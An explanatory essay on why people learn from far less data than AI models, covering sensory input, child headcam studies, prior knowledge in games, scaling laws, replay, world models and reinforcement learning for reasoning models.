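Patel's main reply to the sensory argument is that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If billions of sensory tokens made people intelligent, people who miss most of that input should be less intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer words than the 200 million a hearing adult does. The reader who commented on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes a similar point about people born blind and deafblind people, and suggests plotting them on the same chart as sighted people and models.

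How far this would move the point on the chart depends on what share of the data reaching the brain is visual, which nobody has settled. The commenter believes, without having checked, that it is more than 99%. In that case a child born blind receives about 3 terabytes by the age of 12, and the model's 20 terabytes of text are about seven times as much. The essay's guess is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might together supply as much data as sight. A blind child would then receive half as much data as a sighted child, which is still far more than the model receives.

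The reply shows that a person can learn a language and reason well without sight, which makes any explanation based on the sheer volume of visual data hard to believe. But it doesn't show that words alone would be enough. A blind child can hold a cup, drop it, hear it break and have someone say "cup" at the right moment, so the child learns much of what sight would have taught about cups through other senses. Someone who is both deaf and blind still learns language from other people through touch and movement. A text-only model has none of this experience and has to learn what a cup is from how people write about cups.

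We also can't infer from the reply how much faster the senses make learning. Blind and sighted people may reach the same level after different amounts of experience, and adult general intelligence is too coarse a measure to reveal the difference. The claim about deaf people is even weaker as a claim about quantity, because Patel gives no count of the signs a deaf person sees, and a child who grows up among fluent signers may take in as much conversation as a hearing child.

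### Learning from one child's recordings

Researchers can also test what a child's experience can teach by training a model on it. Vong and colleagues did this in 2024 with recordings from a boy called Sam, who wore a head-mounted camera from age 6 to 25 months. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, the camera recorded 61 hours, about 1% of Sam's waking life, including around 250,000 words, counting repeats. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* reports more than 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances.

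The researchers gave a generic neural network individual frames together with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. It learned to match the two, so that a frame showing a ball went with utterances about balls. When they then tested it with a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Scientific American concluded that a learner does not need preprogrammed assumptions to pick up word meanings from little data. This holds for the words in the test, which named things a camera can see. "Ball" is a good candidate for this kind of learning, but "because" and "yesterday" are not. Unlike a baby, the network was also given transcripts, in which speech is already divided into words.

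*The Richness of Experience* tests models without this help. Raviv and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the eight children in their study, using only the speech around that child, in the order the child heard it. Each model began with random weights. One part of the model cut the sound into 20-millisecond slices and sorted them into 512 types. A second part learned to predict which type would come next. The researchers counted a word as learned when this second part could reliably predict the sounds that made it up.

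The models began to distinguish English speech sounds within the first simulated year and had learned between 36 and 38 of the 39 sounds by about 15 months. They learned thousands of words over two years or more. The researchers compared them with the children using a checklist of 649 common words, on which parents had marked each month the words their child understood. The age at which a model reached a given share of the list differed from the child's by 22 days on average.

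That agreement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had tuned each model to its child, which made the timing partly an input to the experiment. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the model updated its weights, and the age at which the child knew about half the list to set when effective word learning began. They also chose the amount of repetition that gave the best match. The more informative result is that one design, with three adjustable settings, could learn from all eight homes.

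To measure how much speech a model needed, the researchers also trained one on only part of each day's speech for a child they call Coral. With 70% of the speech, the model learned about 90% as many checklist words as with all of it. With 30% it learned 80 words, and with 10%, a little under an hour a day, it learned none. Even 10% adds up to several hundred hours over two years, far more than Sam's camera recorded. Sam's model learned from less because it had pictures, a transcript and an easier test.

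Repetition mattered as much as quantity. The model learned very little from five or fewer passes through the speech Coral heard, and needed 25 to 30. Most of these were replays of recent days, which the researchers added at the end of each simulated day to imitate how the sleeping brain appears to reactivate memories. Coral heard about 10 million words a year, so the model processed at least 250 million. Whether this makes the model less efficient than the child depends on whether replayed memories count as samples and on how often a baby's brain replays the day, which is unknown.

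*Science* published the study in November 2026, and Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni, writing for the Russian science site N+1, reports that the team plans to add gestures and facial expressions. So far the models have been trained only on clean synthetic speech, which the researchers generated from the transcripts to avoid background noise. The models receive no visual input and have not been tested on grammar. The standard for knowing a word is also weaker for the models than for children. A parent ticks "dog" when the child understands it, whereas the model gets credit for predicting how "dog" sounds in context, which it could do without having learned that dogs are animals. The study does support the claim that speech in an ordinary home contains enough regularity for a learner with no built-in knowledge of language to find its sounds and many of its words.

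### Children as active learners

Sam's model and Coral's model had no influence over what was in their recordings, whereas children influence what they hear. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper, *Constructing language*, that this influence is the main reason children learn language so much faster than AI. According to Lancaster University's summary, children create their own opportunities to learn by crawling towards a new toy, putting it in their mouths and pointing at it. An adult may respond to the pointing by naming the toy, even though the child cannot yet ask what it is called.

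The paper combines findings from linguistics, psychology, neuroscience and computing into a framework, but it does not measure how many words a child saves by pointing. An experiment at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology suggests what such a measurement might look like. Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language*, reports that a virtual robot learned language twice as fast after researchers gave it curiosity, and that it made toddler-like grammatical slips along the way. The ratios in the table are much larger than two, starting at 29,000. To account for much of the difference, activity would have to help a child far more than curiosity helped the robot, or combine with several other advantages.

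Frank points out that language models now get some interaction too, since developers use people's reactions to a model's answers in post-training. But this happens after the model has trained on trillions of tokens, whereas a child interacts with people from the start.

### Two learners and two sets of tests

Researchers who compare word counts assume that the child and the model end up with the same skill, but they seldom check this by giving both the same test. Frank notes that researchers tend to give models complicated reasoning problems and children simple tasks with a lot of support. Most experiments with small children also involve objects, pictures or people, which makes them hard to turn into text. Two sets of tasks are meant to make testing more comparable. MEWL covers word learning, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark covers the understanding of other people's behaviour.

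Frank expects a gap to remain even with better tests, because adults pass most of the tests set for language models after hearing and reading far less language than the models were trained on. That argument was strong in 2023 but is weaker now. Frontier models can answer specialist questions in more fields and languages than any one person has studied, and nobody knows how many words a person would need to hear or read to learn all of that.

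The breadth of the training text also makes the ratio hard to interpret. A frontier corpus includes many languages, computer code and technical writing that no 12-year-old has read or would understand. Only part of it can have been necessary for ordinary conversation in English. One way to estimate that part is to train small models on simple material alone. Frank cites TinyStories, a collection of children's stories with a restricted vocabulary, on which small models become surprisingly competent. But the stories were written by a large language model trained on far more text than any child could read, so the small models depend indirectly on much more text than they were trained on.

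## Why people need less data: inherited knowledge, earlier experience and brain size

People learn language from far fewer words than frontier models do, even after a generous allowance for the breadth of the models' training text. The four common explanations are that people use knowledge from earlier experience, inherit something useful from evolution, have brains larger than any model, and learn more from each experience by replaying it or imagining alternatives. All four could be partly right. Researchers can test each one by taking the supposed advantage away from people or giving it to a machine.

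### Earlier experience

Most adults who try a new video game already know that ladders are for climbing, spikes hurt and keys open doors. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by changing the appearance of a game they had built so that players could use less of it. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. The versions in the table have the same layout and rules but look different. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

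| What players saw | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
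| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of the 120 people who saw plain blocks did. With all the cues hidden, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Others gave up, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish it, and the agent about 4 million actions. When the researchers disguised the objects, people needed 6,500 key presses and the agent still needed about 4 million actions, so the ratio of agent actions to human key presses fell from roughly 1,300 to 600. The agent had started with no knowledge of objects such as ladders, so disguising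 them did not slow its learning.

In the larger game, hiding every visual cue made people 11 times slower. If it had the same effect in the smaller game, people would still have needed about 120 times fewer actions than the agent. That remaining advantage may not come from a better way of learning, because the players still had a lot of other knowledge. They knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Turning the game on its side raised the average time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the controls. Dubey and colleagues then built a version with hidden cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had great trouble finishing it, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Nobody has measured how long a person with no relevant knowledge would take, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

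Knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and scored almost four times as much as the players.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) took the opposite approach and gave a machine some of people's knowledge. Its program, EMPA, assumes that a game contains objects of various types, that some of them move or pursue goals, and that something may happen when two of them touch. As it plays, it infers which set of rules best explains what has happened. It then looks for types of object that it hasn't yet observed in contact and plans a route that will bring them together. Once it has a likely set of rules, it simulates possible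 moves and searches for a winning sequence, with extra credit for reaching subgoals such as picking up a key.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple Atari-style games. They scored efficiency by multiplying the share of levels a player completed by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the games. DDQN, an improved version of the 2015 Atari system DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Zelda, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 actions. DDQN took 100,000 actions to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

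EMPA's assumptions help so much because they let a player work out a game's rules from little information. Even with only ten types of object, its language for describing rules allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games, but picking out one takes only about 125 bits of information, because each bit halves the number of candidates. A player who learned a third of a bit from each action would know the rules after about 375 actions, and people typically need a few hundred.

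However, EMPA's developers gave it a lot of help. Instead of the screen image, it receives a list of the objects, where they are and which ones have touched. Its language for describing rules is also part of the language in which the games were written, so the correct rules were always among the candidates. By Chollet's standard, much of the credit belongs to the developers. EMPA also learns differently from DDQN. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its deliberate exploration with largely random moves, it failed badly at games that require a long sequence of steps. We therefore can't attribute the whole thousandfold difference to knowledge.

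These experiments suggest that earlier knowledge accounts for much of the gap when an adult and an untrained network learn the same game. It can't explain the gap in total data in the same way, because a count of every word a person has heard since birth already includes the earlier words. Only experience outside that count, such as sights and sounds, could help explain that gap.

### What the genome can hold

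A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so it may resemble a pretrained model more than a random network. But the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. There are four possibilities for each, so a base pair holds at most 2 bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which allows one byte for each base pair. Two bits are enough, so the genome fits in about 750 megabytes, and this smaller figure makes his argument stronger. He roughly estimates that a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times the size of the genome. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Even if the genome did nothing but describe synapses,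 it would have only one bit for every 17,000 of them.

The genome therefore can't list the strength of every connection the way a model file lists weights. It could still pass on knowledge, because a short set of instructions can produce a large structure, for example by repeating one wiring pattern millions of times. Useful knowledge can also be compact, as with EMPA's assumptions about objects and contact, which fit into an ordinary computer program that would take up very little of the genome's 750 megabytes.

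Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for learning, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whom Patel interviewed, thinks the most important of these are the loss functions, which define the errors the brain learns to reduce. Reward functions similarly guide behaviour by making food, company or novelty feel good and injury feel bad. Such functions may need few instructions to specify, yet they affect everything a person learns afterwards.

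The experiments by Dubey and colleagues give one example of how much a reward can matter. Their smaller game gave no reward until the player finished it, and a standard reinforcement learning method was still far from finishing after 10 million actions. Adding a reward for curiosity, which encouraged the agent to seek out situations it could not yet predict, let it finish in 4 million. It still needed about 1,300 times as many actions as a person.

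The brain may also have a better rule for adjusting its connections, but nobody knows what rule it uses. Language models use backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight contributed to it. Neuroscientists have proposed several alternatives that real neurons could carry out, but so far none has trained large models better than backpropagation does.

The idea that evolution supplied learning rules and rewards is compatible with the size of the genome, but we can't infer from it how much data they save. If the idea is right, someone should be able to write a fairly short program that learns as efficiently as a child, though nobody has done so yet.

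### Brain size

Larger networks usually need less data to reach a given level of performance. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large as the frontier model in Patel's estimate. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 provides a way to estimate how much data this could save. It fitted a formula to the loss of many language models, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

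L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, a and b are constants. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite data.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other combination of N and D gives a lower loss for the same compute. Suppose we make such a model 1% larger and train it on 1% less data. The parameter term falls by about a% of its value, and the data term rises by about b% of its value. Since the model was already optimal, these changes must cancel out:

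a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, so A/N^a = (b/a) × B/D^b

Now suppose that the model can be as large as we like. The parameter term disappears, so we can cut the data to a smaller amount, D′, at which the data term alone is as large as both terms were before:

B/D′^b = A/N^a + B/D^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With DeepMind's published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and found exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of about 7. Patel rounds the limit to 10. By the same reasoning, a model only 20 times larger would need about 4 times less data.

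A saving of this size leaves most of the gap. If a compute-optimal model learned from 15 trillion tokens, an infinitely large one would need about 1.7 trillion. That is still more than 8,000 times the 200 million tokens that Patel estimates an adult has encountered.

The most important assumption in this calculation is that the model starts out compute-optimal. Developers often train a small model on much more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. The Chinchilla recipe is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Kim and colleagues note that some developers now use 2,000. Such a model has a large parameter term, and much of its training text makes up for its small size. If its parameter term were five times its data term, making the model infinitely large would reduce the data it needed by a factor of 6^(1/b), or roughly 130 to 600. Size could therefore explain much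 of the data that small models use, but still not a factor of tens of thousands.

Two other assumptions are that the formula holds for models far larger than any tested and that the training method stays the same. Kim and colleagues found that both can fail when data is scarce. With 200 million tokens and standard training, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one because it fitted the training text too closely. When they penalised large weights more heavily, larger models kept improving, and the exponent for size was 1.02 instead of 0.34. But even when they extrapolated to infinite size, they estimated that the improved method would need only 2.29 times less data than the standard one.

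The formula also treats equal loss as equal skill. People are poor at guessing the next token, and language models were already better at it by 2022. We can use the formula to estimate how much less data a larger model might need to match a smaller one, but not how much data a model needs to reason like a person. Nobody knows whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, many parameters or less than one.

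### Getting more from the same text

The brain may also learn more from each experience by going over it again. Developers can test this idea on a model by training it repeatedly on the same text. The largest data saving Kim and colleagues measured was 3.75-fold, which they got by averaging the predictions of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each; their fivefold figure is an extrapolation. Each model was about 140 times the size given by Chinchilla's recipe for 200 million tokens, so one pass through the text by all five takes about 700 times as much compute as one pass by a single model of that size.

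The same researchers got a larger saving when they trained a pretrained model on mathematics. They trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged their predictions. Together, the copies scored 40.6% across three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on 73 billion tokens, which the researchers describe as a 17.5-fold saving. But they had improved the training settings for their own models, while the 73-billion-token model used an earlier team's settings and might also have scored higher with better ones.

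In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used even more repetition. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Raising the rate moved the model away from its current solution, and lowering it again let the model settle into a new one. The researchers saved a copy at the end of each cycle and trained each new copy partly to match the previous one's predictions. They then combined the copies' predictions, using separate text to decide how much each copy should count.

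After 256 passes through the text, this method was about 12 times as data-efficient as a standard baseline. After 960 passes, it was 12.9 times as efficient, so nearly four times as much training brought only a small further gain. On three tests of science and everyday reasoning, it was about 16 times as data-efficient on average. Training models separately and then averaging them, a much simpler technique, had already made training about 10 times as data-efficient when measured by loss, so it accounted for most of the benefit.

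A developer can also use a model to write additional text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They train a model to write one document in a pair when given the other, then use it to write new documents based on the rest of the collection. This model has learned only from that collection, so it can't bring in knowledge from a larger one, although a separate tool helps to find the pairs.

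In the largest experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens in total but had only 50 billion tokens of real text. It learned more from a mixture of real and synthetic documents than from 20 passes through the real ones. The mixture also gave a significant part of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much real text, up to about 60% on question answering according to the LessWrong essay on the sample efficiency gap. Scores don't rise in proportion to the amount of text, so this doesn't mean the method saved 60% of the data. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to match the documents and write the new ones.

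Some of these savings add up. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that rephrased documents still helped when the researchers also averaged several models. Training a model on text written by an earlier copy of itself did not bring the same additional benefit, probably because it works much like averaging.

Another approach is to prepare a network for language before it has seen any. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes according to a fixed rule based on its neighbours. Lee and colleagues trained models on automata with randomly chosen rules, so that the models had to work out each rule from the grids they had already seen. They hoped that practice at finding hidden rules would help with language. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes an attempt to reproduce one of their results. A short period of automaton training improved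 perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 5.4%. But changing the model's random starting weights improved ordinary training by 9%, and automaton training then gave no advantage.

With good starting weights, automaton training still helped models that saw only 50 million to 100 million tokens of language, roughly as much as a child encounters. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Even with 100 million tokens, using the same compute for more passes through the language data worked better. The models also lost much of their skill at the automata once language training began, which may explain why the automaton training helped so little.

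### Practising in an imagined world

People can learn by imagining events, such as what would happen if they took a different route. A reinforcement learning system can do something similar with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. The system can then train on these predictions, which requires compute but no new experience.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a world model to learn 26 Atari games from the standard two hours of play. The system searches through imagined moves before it chooses a real one. It also uses its latest world model to re-estimate how good each situation in its past experience was. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference score is 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

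These averages combine very different results across games. The system beat the human reference score in 15 of the 26 games. It scored 61,810 in Asterix, where the human score was 8,503, but only 100 in Private Eye, where the human score was 69,571. Private Eye is a detective game with few rewards, so random moves are unlikely to reveal what to do. Imagination seems to help once a system has some idea of what is worth imagining, but it does less to replace a person's knowledge that they should look for clues.

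The amount of additional compute depends on the method. On a set of simulated robot tasks, Wang and colleagues' system predicted 32 states to plan an action, while a competing system with similar results predicted 9,216.

Minecraft is a harder test because a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before digging up a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, the first system to find diamonds without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. Every version the researchers trained found one within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's speed of 20 steps a second. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, not counting their earlier practice.

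Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. It learned to simulate the game, then practised inside the simulation. When tested in Minecraft for an hour at a time, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. An earlier OpenAI system, VPT, learned from about 100 times as much video and rarely got beyond making sticks.

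Dreamer 4 needed to know which keys the player had pressed in only 100 hours of the recordings to predict the effects of actions almost as well as it did with the full record. But training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips. The 2,541 hours of recordings also amount to more than a year of full-time work, and after that much practice most people would find diamonds more often than once in 140 hours. World models have made machines much more efficient than they were, but not yet as efficient as people.

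### Does the gap dissolve?

The 2026 LessWrong essay attributes much of the gap to comparing experienced adults with untrained networks, and large brains with small models. It suggests that world models, synthetic text and replay could close most of the rest, though they would usually require more compute.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, disagrees in the comments. He accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with everything a self-driving car has learned from, but points out that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author replies that a suitable model might be too big for a car's computer. That could explain why no such car is on the road, but it wouldn't stop a laboratory from demonstrating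 the algorithm on larger machines.

They also disagree about whether imagined experience should count. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned from about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes would consider that number an important fact about how it learns even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest. A person who replays a memory usually stops paying attention to the world for a moment, so replay takes up time that could have brought new experience.

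On this view, the model that Mandal and colleagues trained learned from 96 billion tokens, because it processed its 100 million tokens 960 times. That is about 480 times as many as an adult encounters in Patel's estimate. A developer who is running out of text can reasonably ignore the repeats, but a comparison with people depends on how much the brain replays, which is unknown. The comparison between Coral and her model has the same problem. One reader of the essay suggested that people might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

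The essay is more convincing about new tasks than about total data. Hiding familiar cues makes people much worse at a new game, and giving a program the right concepts can bring it close to human speed. For text, the largest measured savings in training from scratch are about 13 to 16 times. Even a 16-fold saving would only cut 15 trillion tokens to a little over 900 billion, more than 4,000 times an adult's total. We can't simply multiply this saving by the one from a larger brain, because part of the benefit of averaging many models already comes from using more parameters. The rest of the essay's case depends on how much people learn from their senses, and on methods that nobody has shown to work across the full range of things people learn.

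Byrnes doubts that the brain is like an enormous language model that learns from less data because of its size, though he concedes that the idea is coherent. His reasons are that the brain keeps learning throughout life, plans with a model of the world and has circuits that look nothing like the layers of a language model. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are still missing, especially a way to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new tasks, but expects these ideas to resemble methods that researchers already use.

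## Learning by practice: reinforcement learning and human training hours

A student who has read a chapter on algebra still has to work through the exercises, and a pretrained language model also improves by attempting problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses far fewer problems than pretraining uses documents, but the model may attempt each problem dozens or thousands of times.

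### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 and produced a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. Each training step had four stages:

1. The training program drew 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding.
2. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled this limit.
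3. A checker compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and rewarded the rollouts that were correct. A smaller program also rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer.
4. The learning algorithm shifted the weights to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If r_i is the reward for rollout i, its advantage is:

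A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. GRPO also limits how far one step can change the model's behaviour.

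Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model reasons well for nine steps and then makes an arithmetic error in the tenth, the algorithm makes all ten less likely. Good steps become more likely only because, over many rollouts, they appear more often in successes than in failures.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million rollouts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training went through the set of questions 1.6 times, which works out to about 208,000 questions and an average of about 26 attempts at each.

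### How little a pass or fail conveys

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information, and only when the model is as likely to pass as to fail. If it passes with probability p, the average information per attempt is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model that fails 99 times in 100 gains almost no information from another failure, and it rarely has a success, which would be informative. If a teacher showed it the one correct answer, it would gain −log₂ p bits, where p is the model's probability of giving that answer. This gain is larger for harder questions.

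| Chance of success | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

GRPO can't even use all of this. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every rollout in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the weights. If the model's success rate is 1 in 100, all 16 rollouts in a group of 16 fail 85% of the time. Developers therefore want problems that the model can solve some of the time.

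A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, so the maximum information per token falls as rollouts get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of its course. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and at most 0.000001 after a million-token task. By this reckoning, the correctness rewards in all of R1-Zero's training contained at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 700 kilobytes. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would have provided more than 8 million times as much.

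People rarely practise with so little feedback. A driving instructor who says "you checked the mirror after you'd already moved out" identifies the mistake, when it happened and what to do next time. At 3 bits per token, that sentence contains about 40 bits, most of them relevant to the task. Models can use feedback like this too. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a system learning to prompt another model needed less than half as many training steps with written critiques of earlier failures as without them.

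However, some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model within ten steps, which is almost impossible with pretraining. It suggests this is because most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to the task, whereas every bit of reward is about success. In practice, reinforcement learning also works better than training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts, even though imitation provides feedback on every token and therefore more bits.

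This is a good answer to the objection that reinforcement learning provides too little information to work. It is weaker evidence of sample efficiency, because ten steps at DeepSeek's settings still involve more than 5,000 attempts. The same essay acknowledges that a few well-chosen bits are enough only when the model can already almost do the task, and that they could not teach it a language from scratch.

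### Training on one problem, or on 817

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model on a single practice problem. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained heavily on mathematics. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

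The model attempted its one problem 1,024 times in every training step. It was solving that problem almost every time before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept rising, in one case until step 2,000, after about 2 million attempts. Late in training, its reasoning on the practice problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working, while its answers to other problems remained readable.

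The model can't have learned much mathematics from the practice problem. One problem that worked well required calculating wind speed from the wind's pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually did every step correctly up to the last, a cube root, and 57.8% of its answers were the correct 12.7. The answer key gave 12.8, so the training helped even though it rewarded a slightly wrong answer.

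Part of the improvement from both the single problem and the larger set came from learning to present answers in the form the checker expected. When the researchers removed the reward for correct answers and encouraged only variety in the output, the MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from the single problem. Even so, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

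Models can also learn from few demonstrations. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained a model to imitate 817 worked solutions, and it scored 57.1% on AIME problems, compared with 6.5% for an earlier model trained on about 100 times as many examples. Ye and colleagues argue that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and learned from the solutions how to use it in long reasoning. They note that Llama 3's developers used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, twice as many as in Llama 2's entire training text.

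The 817 problems were also selected from a pool of tens of millions. Ye and colleagues discarded the easier ones using several models, including DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained by practice on a very large scale. This selection is fair, since a student with a well-chosen textbook benefits from the same kind, but the figure of 817 counts only the additional training data.

### Does practice add ability or bring it out?

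If a model can gain so much from one problem, it may have had most of the ability already. Researchers test this by letting the model try each problem many times before and after reinforcement learning. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

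Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Training seems to have made the usual routes to an answer more likely and some rare routes less likely, so the trained models could no longer solve a few problems that the base models occasionally solved.

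With enough attempts, a model may guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the problems it solved least often. For 24 of 25 such problems from a test of school mathematics, the model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the coding results, since a program has to pass every test.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens accounted for a model's improvement after reinforcement learning, which had raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the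 trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%.

This fits the view that the base model already knew most of the mathematics, but replacing 4% of the tokens is a bigger change than it appears. Each substituted token changes what the base model writes next, and the solutions became almost twice as long. Fixed rules for inserting reflective words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect, so the trained model must have learned something about which tokens to choose and when.

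Bringing out an existing ability can also matter greatly in practice. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. Training that raises its reliability to 99% per step raises its success rate on the whole task to 82%. Nobody would have found this ability by sampling the base model, but these gains end once each step is reliable.

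Some experiments do show models learning tasks they apparently could not do before. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help, because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time, but then its success rate rose suddenly and eventually reached 100%.

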